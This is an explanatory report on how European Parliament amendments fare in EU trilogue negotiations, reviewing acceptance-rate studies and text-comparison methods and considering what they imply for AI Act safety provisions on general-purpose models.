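# Which European Parliament amendments survive trilogues, and what that means for AI safety provisions

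## How a Parliament amendment becomes EU law

The European Union makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, drafts a proposal. The two co-legislators are the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, in which ministers represent the governments of the 27 member states. Both must approve an identical text for it to become law, and they have up to three rounds, called readings, to agree on one. The procedure covers 85 policy areas, according to the European Parliament's *All you need to know about the ordinary legislative procedure*.

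On most contested laws, Parliament and the Council agree on a common text in trilogues, which are informal closed meetings between their negotiators and the Commission's. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Del Monte's *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, dates the first ones to 1994, when Germany chaired the Council. They became routine after the Amsterdam Treaty, in force from 1999, allowed Parliament and the Council to finish a law at first reading.

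Parliament enters a trilogue with a list of amendments to the Commission's proposal, sometimes several hundred. Some become law unchanged, some are changed, and others are dropped. Political scientists have tried to measure these proportions for more than twenty years, mainly to find out how much power Parliament has. The proportions also matter for AI safety. In 2023 Parliament wrote duties to test AI models and reduce serious harm into its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and those duties then had to get through trilogues.

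### In Parliament: from one member's idea to a mandate

In a hypothetical case, the Commission proposes safety rules for a class of products, and one member of Parliament thinks manufacturers should have to hire an outside laboratory to test each product before selling it. The proposal contains no such requirement.

The proposal goes first to the lead committee, the parliamentary committee responsible for its subject. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* defines the rapporteur as the member who drafts Parliament's report and speaks for Parliament on the file. Under the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020), the committee first allots the file to one of the political groups, which are cross-border party families, and that group picks the rapporteur. The other groups can each name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file for them.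 Other committees may also propose amendments, with rights that depend on the procedure. More than four did so on the AI Act.

Any member can table amendments in committee, and on contested files many do. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs then negotiate in private to find text that a majority will support. They write compromise amendments, each of which replaces several tabled amendments on the same point. For example, if five members table testing clauses, the compromise might keep a requirement for testing by an outside laboratory but limit it to high-risk products. If the committee adopts the compromise, the five originals fall without a separate vote. The rapporteur has then merged and narrowed the clause before negotiations with the Council begin. The rapporteur can also leave a clause out of the compromises. Its author may still get a vote on it, but it will probably lose without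 the support of the larger political groups.

Next the committee adopts its report and decides, by a majority of all its members, whether to open negotiations. If it does, the report becomes the mandate, the text that Parliament's negotiators take into the trilogue as their opening position. The committee must announce its decision to the full Parliament in plenary, and a tenth of Parliament's members can force a vote on it if they ask by the end of the next day. Since July 2024, a committee that gave an opinion on the file can also ask for a vote. Committees adopted 187 such mandates in the 2019–2024 term, and opponents challenged 20 and lost every time, according to Parliament's activity report, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. So for most files, a few dozen committee members decide whether an amendment like the testing clause goes any further.

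The alternative is a plenary mandate. The full Parliament votes on amendments to the proposal and sends the file back to the committee to negotiate on that basis. A clause adopted in committee has to win again in plenary. A clause that lost in committee gets another chance, but it needs more backing than before. According to the European Parliament's *Terminology for parliamentary work* (2024), only the lead committee, the political groups and large enough groups of members, in practice a few dozen, can table amendments in plenary. Parliament adopted 93 plenary mandates in 2019–2024, a third of its first-reading mandates and a larger share than in the previous term. Its officials think the share may have risen because plenary votes help with complicated files on which several committees have a claim.

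Either route makes the clause a Parliament amendment, which is a change to the Commission's proposal that Parliament as an institution has adopted, rather than one that a single member has tabled.

### In the Council: a rival version

Meanwhile the Council prepares its own text. National experts go through the Commission's proposal in a working party, one of the Council's more than 150 preparatory bodies. Their draft goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU (or, for many subjects, their deputies). Coreper settles much of what the experts could not. Ministers then approve, without further discussion, the points Coreper has agreed on. Coreper often approves the Council's negotiating mandate itself. When the ministers adopt the mandate instead, it is called a general approach. The member state that holds the Council Presidency, which changes every six months,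 chairs the meetings at each of these levels and negotiates for the Council in trilogues.

On most files the Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states can therefore block a text if together they hold more than 35 per cent of the population.

The Council revises the same proposal separately, often before Parliament has finished, rather than accepting or rejecting Parliament's amendments one by one. If the Council's text also has a testing clause, even a weak one, the two sides can negotiate a compromise between the two versions. If it has none, the Presidency has no authority to accept Parliament's clause and must go back to Coreper to ask for it. Because Parliament's committees debate in public, Council officials have a fair idea by the time they negotiate of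 which political groups care about the clause and which merely tolerate it.

### In the trilogue, and after it

The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, the committee chair or a vice-chair presides over it, and shadow rapporteurs from the other groups may take part. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with the Commission, Parliament and Council texts side by side and a fourth column for compromise wording added during the talks. Staff do much of the drafting in technical meetings between the political sessions.

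The fourth column may end up with Parliament's clause word for word, or with nothing, in which case the law contains no more on testing than the Commission's draft did. Negotiators can also weaken the clause in many ways, for example by letting the manufacturer choose between an outside laboratory and its own staff, or by requiring tests only "where appropriate".

Negotiators can also move an amendment from an article, which creates binding duties, to a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain the law's purpose. A recital creates no duty by itself, so manufacturers don't have to obey a testing clause that has been moved there. Negotiators can instead leave the details to a delegated act, a supplementary rule that the Commission adopts later. The law then requires manufacturers to test, but the Commission decides later what counts as a test. The European Parliament's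 officials describe the use of such later acts as controversial in many of the 2019–2024 negotiations.

The Commission's official task is to help Parliament and the Council reconcile their positions, but Del Monte cites an expert who argued in 2020 that it often goes further and defends its original draft. It has leverage to do so because, under the treaties, the Council can amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes only by unanimity, and the Commission can withdraw the proposal in exceptional cases.

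A trilogue deal still needs approval from both Parliament and the Council. In Parliament, the lead committee takes a single vote on the whole text, and then the plenary votes. Members may in principle table amendments at that point, but any that passed would force a new round of talks with the Council and give it less reason to trust Parliament's next team of negotiators. The EU's General Court observed in 2018 that Parliament and the Council mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial change. A member who dislikes what happened to the testing clause can, in effect, only accept or reject the whole law.

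The Council's approval has lately been less of a formality. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on rules for people who work through digital platforms and on a directive about large companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains, but neither deal had a qualified majority in the Council. The platform law needed more trilogues and a second agreement in February 2024. The supply-chain directive got its majority in March, after Parliament accepted that it would apply to fewer companies. Coreper also rejected deals on social security coordination in 2019 and 2021, and that file was still open when the term ended. So a Parliament amendment can survive the trilogue intact and still be weakened afterwards, when governments want a further concession and Parliament's negotiators don't want to lose a nearly finished law.

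If the deal holds, the plenary adopts the agreed text as Parliament's first-reading position, the Council approves that position, and the act is then signed and published. Lawyers who specialise in legal language tidy the wording along the way.

### Why the official record cannot show who won

This order of events makes the formal record an unreliable measure of influence. In a first-reading agreement, Parliament votes after the deal is made, so its position already contains both sides' gains and the wording that satisfied nobody. The Council then formally accepts Parliament's amendments to the Commission's proposal. Comparing Parliament's first-reading position with the finished law would therefore suggest that the Council gives Parliament everything it asks for. If the Council had insisted on deleting the testing clause, the clause would be missing from Parliament's official position, with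 no sign there that Parliament had wanted it.

Parliament publishes its negotiating mandate, meaning the committee's report or the amendments that the plenary adopted before the talks, so researchers can see what it wanted. The intermediate versions of the four-column document, which would show when a clause changed and in exchange for what, are much harder to obtain. In *De Capitani v European Parliament* (2018), the General Court held that the institutions may refuse access to such documents only with a proper justification in each case. Parliament granted every request for negotiating documents in 2019–2024, but the institutions still do not publish them routinely, so researchers have to know to request them.

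Early second-reading agreements are a partial exception. Parliament adopts its first-reading position before the talks and uses it as the mandate, so its own amendments stand in the record. Sixty of the files that the co-legislators completed in 2019–2024 ended this way. Almost all of them concerned spending programmes in the EU's long-term budget, on which the outgoing Parliament had voted shortly before the 2019 election. They are therefore a poor sample for judging Parliament's influence on other areas, such as product regulation.

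### How common trilogues are

First-reading agreements were in the minority two decades ago. The shares below come from the European Parliament's activity report and cover all files the co-legislators completed in each five-year term.

| Term | Files | First reading | Early second reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 405 | 28% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 2004–2009 | 447 | 72% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
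| 2009–2014 | 495 | 85% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 2014–2019 | 401 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 2019–2024 | 415 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

Parliament and the Council reached every agreement of the latest complete term at first or early second reading. No file has gone to a third reading since 2013.

Parliament counted 1,185 trilogues on 346 files in 2014–2019 and 973 trilogues in 2019–2024. The drop is mostly due to the crises of the later term. The co-legislators completed 118 files without any trilogue in 2019–2024, against 28 in the term before, mainly because of urgent and often uncontroversial measures on Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Del Monte's total of 973 meetings on 415 proposals includes those 118 files. Excluding them leaves 297 files with a little over three meetings each, about the same as in the previous term, though this average is rough because some meetings concerned files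 that were still unfinished in 2024. The AI Act took five trilogues, all in 2023, the busiest year of the term.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, are a useful case because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. Everything the law now requires of their developers therefore came in later, through Parliament, the Council or the trilogue itself, and both co-legislators' mandates are public. Some of these requirements are safety provisions in the strict sense that they oblige developers to assess, test for, reduce or report serious harm from a model.

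## How many amendments the Council accepts, and which ones

Whether Parliament did well on the AI Act's safety provisions depends partly on how its amendments usually do. The standard measure is the acceptance rate, the share of Parliament's amendments that the Council accepts in full or in part. Published figures for Parliament's success range from under a third to more than four-fifths, largely because researchers count different things.

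### Partial credit

The share of Parliament's amendments that the Council accepts is hard to calculate because the Council often accepts only part of an amendment, or agrees with its aim but rewrites the wording. When the Council disagrees with Parliament's first reading, it adopts its own text, called the common position, and attaches a statement of reasons. The statement sorts Parliament's amendments into those the Council has incorporated fully, partly or only "in principle".

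Two political scientists turned these labels into scores in a large count published in 2016. An amendment scores 1 if the Council incorporated it fully, 0.5 if partly or in principle, 0.75 if the statement uses the vaguer label "fully or partly incorporated", and 0 if the Council rejected it. In their worked example, Parliament makes 100 amendments, of which 20 are labelled fully incorporated, 30 partly or in principle, and 50 "fully or partly incorporated". The score is (20 × 1 + 50 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.725. The Council rejected none of these amendments outright, but only 20 were certainly incorporated in full. Accepting 73 amendments in full and rejecting the other 27 would give almost the same score, 0.73.

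The large count covers 16,939 amendments on 350 files from the two parliamentary terms between 1999 and 2009. It scores each reading of a file separately, giving 540 scores. Many are 100 per cent by definition. For instance, if a law passes at first reading, the Council must have accepted every amendment in Parliament's text. The average score was 64 per cent over all 540 readings, but 44 per cent over the 216 readings where the score could be below 100 per cent (45 per cent in the first term and 41 per cent in the second).

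I would not put much weight on the 64 per cent figure. It mixes real disagreements with readings that score 100 automatically, and it doesn't match the published components, since 324 readings at 100 per cent and 216 at 44 per cent would average about 78 per cent. The 44 per cent figure is a better guide to what the Council does when it objects, but it describes only one stage of a file, and an amendment the Council refuses at one reading can come back at the next.

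The weights are arbitrary, so the researchers also tried 0.65 and 0.85 in place of 0.75, 0.4 and 0.6 in place of 0.5, and full credit for every partial acceptance. The factors that predicted success stayed almost the same, and only two lost statistical significance under the full-credit rule. The average would rise under that rule.

### The missing trilogues

The large count leaves out files on which the institutions reached an informal deal before the first or second reading. Excluding them removed 8.5 per cent of the observations from the 1999–2004 term and 54.4 per cent from 2004–2009.

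Excluding such files made sense because Parliament's official amendments on them already contain the deal, so including them would push the rate towards 100 per cent without measuring influence. But the exclusion makes the 44 per cent figure much less useful for understanding trilogues, because it comes from a way of making laws that has nearly disappeared.

To check whether the exclusions distorted their comparison of the two terms, the researchers modelled which files ended in informal deals. In both terms, deals became more common the longer the fast route had existed and less common shortly before an election, while the rapporteur's ideological distance from the Council made no difference. This supports comparing the two terms, but it doesn't show that the Council treats an amendment in a trilogue as it treats one that arrives in writing.

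### Who proposes, and how many

The same researchers used a statistical model to relate each reading's score to the rapporteur, the committee and the file. The figures below are changes in the acceptance rate, in percentage points, with the other factors held constant. "Outside expertise" means political or professional experience in the committee's field gained before entering Parliament or outside it.

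| Change | 1999–2004 | 2004–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapporteur one unit further from the Council on European integration | −1.9 | no clear effect |
| Committee one unit further from the Council on the left–right scale | no clear effect | −38.6 |
| Rapporteur from one of the large groups | +6.5 | +8.1 |
| Every committee member has outside expertise, rather than none | +17.9 | +56.5 |
| Rapporteur has outside expertise | −11.2 | no clear effect |
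| Rapporteur's national party sits in the Council | −7.1 | no clear effect |
| One more amendment on the file | −0.1 | similar |
| Parliament makes all its amendments in plenary, rather than none | +20.8 | +77.9 |

Some of these numbers describe larger changes than occur in practice. Committees in the second term lay between 0.23 and 1.12 units from the Council on the left–right scale, so the gap between the nearest and the furthest corresponded to a difference of about 35 points. That is still large, but with only 141 readings in that term it is hard to separate the effect of a committee's politics from that of its subject. Similarly, moving all amendments to the plenary is unrealistic. The plenary's share was 19 per cent in the first term and 25 per cent in the second, and raising it by ten percentage points would go with a gain of roughly two points in the first term and eight in the second.

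The researchers think the Council trusts plenary amendments more because they show what the whole chamber wants. Alternatively, the Council may have already agreed to some of them. The researchers excluded informal deals that left traces in the documents, but they may have missed others.

A file with 100 more amendments has an acceptance rate about ten percentage points lower, but contested files attract more amendments, so a rapporteur who halved the list wouldn't necessarily get more of the remaining amendments accepted.

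A committee full of experts did better, but an expert rapporteur did worse in the first term. In the second term, results fell by about one point for each extra year the rapporteur had served, and by about six for each extra year the committee had handled this kind of file. The researchers suspect that experienced negotiators overreach, but these negotiators may also get the harder files. The data can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers say they can't tell why a given negotiator does worse.

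### Two transport laws

*Reconsidering the European Parliament's Legislative Influence* (Häge and Kaeding, 2007) compares an informal deal with the formal procedure. It examines two directives that the Commission proposed on the same day in October 2003, one on enforcing drivers' working-time limits and one creating a Europe-wide driving licence. The same parliamentary committee, Council working party and ministers dealt with both. The licence directive passed at second reading after an informal deal. The driving-time directive went to conciliation, in which equal-sized delegations from Parliament and the Council try to agree on a text after two readings have failed to produce one.

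Häge and Kaeding followed each amendment to the finished law instead of scoring each reading, which makes a big difference. At first reading, the Council rejected 32 of Parliament's 38 amendments to the driving-time directive (84 per cent). Parliament brought many of them back and added some new ones, and by the end the Council had rejected 27 of 50 (54 per cent).

An amendment counted as "largely adopted" if more than half of its words got into the law and "partially adopted" if fewer did. A separate grade covered changes that moved the text towards neither side.

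| Parliament's amendments | Driving time (conciliation, 50 amendments) | Driving licences (informal deal, 93 amendments) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in full | 12% | 24% |
| Adopted in full or largely | 24% | 33% |
| Adopted at least partially | 46% | 44% |
| Rejected | 54% | 54% |

Parliament did twice as well with the informal deal if only full adoption counts, and slightly worse if partial adoption also counts. Häge and Kaeding acknowledge that their conclusion depends on what counts as adoption.

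Acceptance depended partly on whether an amendment was to an article, which is binding, or a recital, which is not. In conciliation, the Council at least partially accepted five of Parliament's six amendments to recitals, but only 18 of 44 to articles. In the informal deal on driving licences, it at least partially accepted two of nine amendments to recitals and 39 of 84 to articles. Counting only articles, the informal deal had the higher acceptance rate even when partial acceptances are included, at 46 per cent against 41 per cent in conciliation.

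Häge and Kaeding think Parliament gains because the Council is short of time, not because of trilogues as such. The deputy ambassadors who would have to sit in conciliation also prepare ministers' meetings in six policy areas, so the Council makes concessions to avoid it. Parliament spreads its work over some twenty committees and can wait. Conciliation has since fallen out of use, so it is unclear how much the threat of it still influences the Council. Their study also compares only two laws, although the pair is well matched.

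### Demands that the Council contested

*The conditions for the success of the European Parliament's amendments* (Kirpsza, 2016) covers 611 laws from 1999–2009, a larger sample that includes trilogues. Kirpsza counted demands instead of formal amendments. A demand had to change something central in the Commission's proposal, and the Council had to oppose it. Several amendments on the same point counted as one demand, and one amendment that raised several disputed points counted as several. Of the 2,000 demands, 1,405 (70 per cent) made it into law.

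The rate is higher than the 44 per cent in the large count, even though Kirpsza kept only contested demands. One reason is that Kirpsza looked at the final law, after Parliament had had every chance to insist. Another is that Kirpsza scored each demand as either a success or a failure, so one that survived in diluted form could count as a full success.

The success rate varied by subject, from about 80 per cent in development policy to 56 per cent in tax and customs. It was 66.5 per cent for environmental demands. Kirpsza then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last column converts each multiplier into the chance of success for a demand that would otherwise have had an even chance.

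| Factor | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission supports the demand | 3.6 | 78% |
| The demand concerns democracy or human rights | 3.1 | 75% |
| Proposal and adoption both fall in the last 20 months of a term | 2.0 to 2.2 | 67–69% |
| The institutions negotiate in trilogues | 1.7 | 63% |
| The demand concerns Parliament's own powers | 1.7 | 63% |
| The rapporteur comes from the Presidency's country | 1.5 | 59% |
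| The file belongs to a package of several proposals | 1.4 | 59% |
| Ten points more support in the committee vote | 1.2 | 55% |
| The demand concerns money | 0.64 | 39% |

The odds that the Council accepted a Parliament amendment also rose by about 1 per cent for each additional file the Presidency was handling. They fell by a little under 1 per cent for each extra recital, which Kirpsza used as a sign of a law's importance, so 50 more recitals would lower an even chance to about 41 per cent. Trading concessions within a single proposal, the Council's voting rule, and whether the file was one of the Presidency's declared priorities made no measurable difference.

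*How to Win the Brussels Game* (Kirpsza 2018) presents these results in English as techniques that Parliament can use, but some of the advice goes further than the evidence. One technique is to drag negotiations out until the end of the term. The variable behind it covers only laws that the Commission proposed and the co-legislators adopted within the last 20 months of the term, and the average law took 20 months. These laws therefore took no longer than average, and they may simply have been easier.

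The trilogue result has a similar problem, because the institutions choose whether to hold trilogues and are more likely to do so when a deal looks possible. Kirpsza's explanation is that small, private meetings make the negotiators more cooperative. That may be true, but these data can't rule out that the result comes from when the institutions choose to hold trilogues.

The model classifies 72.5 per cent of the demands correctly, only slightly more than the 70 per cent that guessing "success" every time would get. The factors shift the odds on average, some of them by a lot, but someone who knew all of them for a particular safety amendment would still have a poor idea of whether it would survive.

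### Three verdicts on conciliation

In studies of conciliation, the reported share of amendments accepted depends heavily on who is counting. In an internal count reported by the newspaper *European Voice* (Watson, 2000), Parliament's officials found that 81 per cent of its amendments were accepted across 17 conciliations in the 13 months to July 2000.

König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007), in *Bicameral Conflict Resolution in the European Union*, studied 73 disputes that went to conciliation between 1999 and 2002. They asked insiders, mostly rapporteurs, where each side had started and where the dispute ended. Parliament won 56 per cent of the disputes, the Council won 26 per cent, and 18 per cent were ties.

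*Explaining negotiations in the conciliation committee* (Franchino and Mariotto, 2012) used software that compares word frequencies to analyse 179 files from 1993 to early 2012. The final text was closer to Parliament's version in only 30 per cent of them. Some of the gap with König and colleagues' results comes from the longer period, since the Council held more formal power before 1999. But even for the 54 files that König and colleagues covered, Franchino and Mariotto put Parliament's success at 39 per cent. They call the differences between the two sets of results "glaring".

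One explanation for the Council's advantage is who sits on the committee. The Council's delegation includes every government, while Parliament's includes only a small share of its members. The full Parliament can then only approve or reject the result, which gives its delegation a lot of freedom to compromise. The ministers' representatives have much less, because they must reach agreement among themselves in the committee. The Council can therefore credibly say that it can't move, and expect Parliament's more flexible negotiators to give way.

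The two studies disagree less about what helps Parliament. Both find that Commission support matters. In Franchino and Mariotto's model, Parliament's chance of winning falls by about 14 percentage points if the Commission rejects all of Parliament's amendments instead of half. König and colleagues also find that unity matters. With other factors held at their average, Parliament's chance of winning was about 15 per cent when it was badly split and about 65 per cent when it was fully united. The Council did better in disputes over several issues at once.

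Franchino and Mariotto find that a rapporteur from one of the two largest groups raises Parliament's chance by 13 to 15 points, while a unanimity requirement in the Council lowers it by about 25. The first result agrees with the large count, though König and colleagues found no clear effect of the rapporteur's group. Parliament also did about 12 points worse on new laws than on amendments to existing ones, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Franchino and Mariotto reason that if talks on a new law fail, governments keep their national rules and Parliament gets nothing. That reasoning would apply to the AI Act.

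The most consistent finding here is that the Council tends to accept amendments the Commission supports. This holds for the demands Kirpsza studied and in both conciliation studies, which use different data and methods. Part of the pattern may arise because the Commission backs amendments it expects the Council to accept. Even so, the Commission's position is probably the most useful single thing to know in advance about a safety amendment.

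### A comma and a ban

The main objection to these rates is that most of them treat every amendment alike. Amie Kreppel, a political scientist who studied the success of Parliament's amendments in the 1990s, wrote that "not all amendments are created equal". Suppose Parliament adopts 100 amendments to a product safety law. Eighty correct cross-references, tidy definitions or add a passing mention of small businesses. The other twenty require outside testing, set limits or ban a product. If the Council accepts only the eighty, Parliament's acceptance rate is 80 per cent, even though it lost every amendment it cared about.

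Repetition distorts acceptance rates further. Häge and Kaeding point out that a law's scope may come up in several places, so one change of substance can produce several amendments. Counting them separately gives that change extra weight. Parliament can also change the rate without changing the law, by leaving out amendments it knows the Council will refuse or adding some it is happy to trade away.

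The large count deliberately gives every amendment the same weight despite all this, on the grounds that an outsider can't reliably judge importance across every subject and constituency. A change that means nothing to environmentalists may mean a great deal to farmers, and a small edit can be politically contested. Häge and Kaeding also use equal weights, as a second-best choice, but they separate recitals from articles.

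I find this convincing for a study of all EU law, where the question is how powerful Parliament is in general. I find it much less convincing for a question about one kind of provision, because someone who asks what happens to safety amendments has already decided what counts as important.

Kreppel responded to the problem by sorting amendments by type, for example separating those that clarify a text from those that change the policy, and then ranking the types. The paper with the large count objects that this implicitly ranks amendments by importance. It does, but readers can at least see the ranking and dispute it. Kirpsza does something similar by excluding amendments that were trivial or that the Council didn't oppose, but this filter can't show how much Parliament achieved without Council opposition.

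### Scoring ambition

The most developed alternative comes from research on environmental law. *Is Co-decision Good for the Environment* (Burns and Carter, 2010) ranks Parliament's amendments by how strong an ecological commitment they made and, separately, by how important they were. The dataset *European Parliament Environmental Amendments, 1999-2009* applies this approach to 7,094 plenary amendments on 113 laws. Each amendment has separate scores for ambition, legislative importance and how far the Commission and the Council adopted it.

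*Enlargement and the Environment* (Burns, Carter and Worsfold, 2012) found that after the EU's 2004 enlargement Parliament got more of its environmental amendments into law, but that the amendments were less radical. A further analysis of environmental amendments from the same decade found that Parliament had become less successful with the strong green ones in particular. A plain acceptance rate would show only that Parliament was gaining influence, while the separate scores show that it was losing some on the measure an environmental campaigner would care about.

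Burns (2019), in *In the eye of the storm*, suggests that as informal contacts with the Council grew, members of Parliament learned what the Council would accept and increasingly proposed that. Ambitious amendments had made sense when Parliament expected to lose most of them anyway. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that Parliament is strong or that its amendments have become less ambitious.

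Burns also switched from studying amendments to studying whole laws, because Parliament now tends to vote on an agreed text in one go and single amendments have become hard to trace. She scored each Commission proposal and the final law on a five-point scale. Of the 70 laws in her tables, all proposed from 2004 onwards, 54 kept the same score, 11 ended higher and 5 ended lower.

These whole-law scores can hide changes that cancel out. On a batteries law, for example, Parliament gave one type of battery an extra year on the market but brought another type under the rules. Burns therefore looked at some files in detail. A law on plastic bags became stronger because Parliament and the Council both wanted targets that the Commission had left out. Few producers in the EU had reason to fight it. Parliament also pushed for tighter limits on air pollution, but that law became weaker after the farming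 lobby and some governments objected to its rules on methane. On water pollution, Parliament itself moved three drugs from the list with binding standards to a watch list, partly because of the cost of treating waste water. Burns concludes that the outcome depends mostly on who pays, whether a powerful industry organises, and where the Council stands.

Her scale could be adapted to safety provisions fairly easily. The middle column below paraphrases it, and the right-hand column gives one possible version for AI.

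| Score | Burns's scale for environmental law | A possible version for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ambitious binding limits, clear deadlines, credible monitoring | A binding duty to test for or reduce a serious harm, with a clear deadline and a check by someone outside the company |
| 4 | An advance on current law, but with long deadlines, exemptions or limited monitoring | A binding duty with wide exemptions or a long delay, or one where the developer checks its own work |
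| 3 | A stated commitment with little sign of deadlines or resources | Encouragement to test, or a duty with no clear content or date |
| 2 | No discernible effect | Rewording that changes neither the duties nor who must follow them |
| 1 | Weakens current law | Removes, narrows or delays an existing safety duty |

The testing clause from the product safety example would start with a score of 5 if Parliament asked for tests by an outside laboratory before a fixed date. The score would drop to 4 if the final law let manufacturers use their own staff, and to 3 if the law required tests only "where appropriate" and set no date. The weighted count would probably be 0.5 in both cases, because the Council had accepted the amendment in part.

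The scale would need some changes for AI because Burns measures ambition against existing law, and there was no EU law of this kind for general-purpose AI models. Almost any duty would therefore look like progress. A fairer test would score Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the final text separately, which is possible when both mandates are public. Two people should do the scoring independently, preferably without knowing which clauses survived.

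Definitions are harder to score. An amendment that changes which models count as dangerous may contain no duty, so a careless coder would give it a 2, but it can decide whether the strictest duties apply to fifty companies or to three. This is a good reason to keep the separate importance score that Burns and Carter used, and to give a definition the importance of the duties that depend on it.

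## Who shaped the final text: evidence from documents and positions

To count amendments, researchers have to decide what one amendment is and how much each one matters. They can avoid both decisions by using a computer to measure the differences between whole documents, such as the Commission's proposal and the finished law. They can also find out what each institution wanted on each disputed point and measure how far the outcome is from it. The document comparisons suggest that very little of the text of EU law originates in trilogues. The comparisons of positions mostly suggest that the Council does better than Parliament where the two disagree, which at first seems to conflict with the higher acceptance rates.

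### Measuring changes word by word

A minimum-edit-distance algorithm finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one text into another. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, adapted this method to legislation in a program called DocuToads. It recognises four kinds of change: adding a word, deleting a word, replacing one word with another, and moving a passage.

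Suppose a clause in Parliament's mandate reads "Manufacturers must test each product before sale", and the final law reads "Manufacturers may test each new product before sale". The program makes a grid with Parliament's words across the top and the law's words down the side. If the two words for a cell match, the cell gets a number one higher than the cell diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise it gets zero.

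| | Manufacturers | must | test | each | product | before | sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturers** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **may** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **test** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **each** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **new** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **product** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **before** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
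| **sale** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Unchanged text appears as a diagonal of rising numbers, and edits appear as breaks in it. The "must" column contains only zeros, so the law no longer has that word. The "may" row contains only zeros, so that word is new. This row and column meet at the same break, and the program treats them as one replacement. The "new" row also contains only zeros but has no column of zeros to pair with, so it is an addition.

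The program then works backwards from the bottom right corner to the top left, taking the permitted step with the lowest score each time. An unchanged word scores 0, a replacement or a move scores 1, and an addition or deletion scores 2. The program outputs a list of the edits and a total, which is 2 in this case.

DocuToads improves on the older Levenshtein algorithm mainly by detecting when text has been moved. If drafters move a 100-word paragraph to another part of the law, Levenshtein counts 100 deletions and 100 additions, while DocuToads counts one move.

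The example also shows the weakness of the method. Changing "must" to "may" abolishes the duty to test, while adding "new" only narrows it, but each counts as one edit. Hermansson and Cross defend the word count by arguing that legal drafters choose words precisely and that legislators fight over exact wording. This argument supports averages over many laws better than it supports the score for any single clause. They also argue that moving text rarely changes policy much, which is reasonable for reordered articles, but DocuToads could also count moving a testing clause into a non-binding recital as a single edit.

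To check DocuToads, Hermansson and Cross used 20 laws that had gone to conciliation, in which Franchino and Mariotto had identified 525 substantive amendments by hand. For each law they compared Parliament's text with the Council's, and each of those with the final text, which gave 60 pairs of documents. The number of edits DocuToads found accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the number of hand-coded amendments, compared with 73 per cent for Levenshtein distance. When they repeated the test on 2,328 individual articles, the figures were 76 and 70 per cent.

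Some of this agreement is probably due to length, since a longer law has room for more amendments and more edits. The hand count also gave every substantive amendment equal weight. The check therefore shows that DocuToads is good at finding amendments, but gives little evidence of whether it can tell important ones from unimportant ones.

Wordfish did poorly on the same test. Franchino and Mariotto had used this word-frequency software to find that Parliament won only 30 per cent of conciliations. Hermansson and Cross report that it agreed with the hand coding about which institution had won for only nine of the 20 laws. They were promoting a rival program, but their result is still a good reason to trust the 30 per cent figure less.

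### Where the words of a law come from

In *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, Laloux and Delreux asked where each word of a finished law first appeared. They studied 278 laws from December 2012 to December 2018 that had gone through trilogues. They removed punctuation and very common words, then reduced the remaining words to their stems, so that "conformed" and "conformation" both became "conform".

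They then sorted the words of each law by origin. Words already in the Commission's proposal counted as the Commission's. Of the remainder, words in Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate or both counted as the co-legislators'. The rest must have entered during the trilogue.

| Where the word first appears | Average share of the final law |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 63% |
| Both mandates | 24% |
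| Parliament's mandate only | 6% |
| Council's mandate only | 3% |
| None of these, so added in the trilogue | 4% |

These percentages come from a 2019 conference draft. The published version, *The origins of EU legislation* (Laloux and Delreux, 2021), covers 219 laws from the same years and reaches the same broad conclusions, that most of the text comes from the Commission's proposal and that trilogues add little new content.

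In the draft, Laloux and Delreux treat the 33 per cent that comes from the two mandates as the product of trading concessions. This overstates the role of trading. Words that appear in both mandates account for 24 of the 33 points, and neither side had to concede anything in the trilogue to get them. Only the other nine points, which are words that just one side had asked for, could have come from a trade at that stage.

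Laloux and Delreux suggest two reasons why the figure of 3 per cent may understate the influence of the Council, which most researchers consider the stronger of the two institutions. The Council usually adopts its mandate after Parliament and can copy the parts of Parliament's text that it likes, which moves those words into the "both mandates" row. It also tends to stay closer to existing law, so it often wants to remove provisions rather than add them. For example, if Parliament proposes a 100-word clause on outside testing and neither the Council's mandate nor the final law includes anything on the subject, the Council has got exactly what it wanted without contributing any words.

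The 4 per cent figure needs similar care. In a 20,000-word law, it would be about 800 words, and those words probably cluster around the hardest disagreements, because negotiators mostly need new wording where neither side will accept the other's version. They might set the threshold above which a duty applies, delay a deadline by two years, or add "where appropriate" to a testing requirement.

Negotiators also make many decisions that add no new wording. They choose between Parliament's clause and the Council's, restore a Commission sentence that one side wanted to delete, or drop a clause. Because the method starts from the finished law, it can't detect amendments that failed. The 4 per cent therefore measures only how much text negotiators write in trilogues, which is much less than what they decide there.

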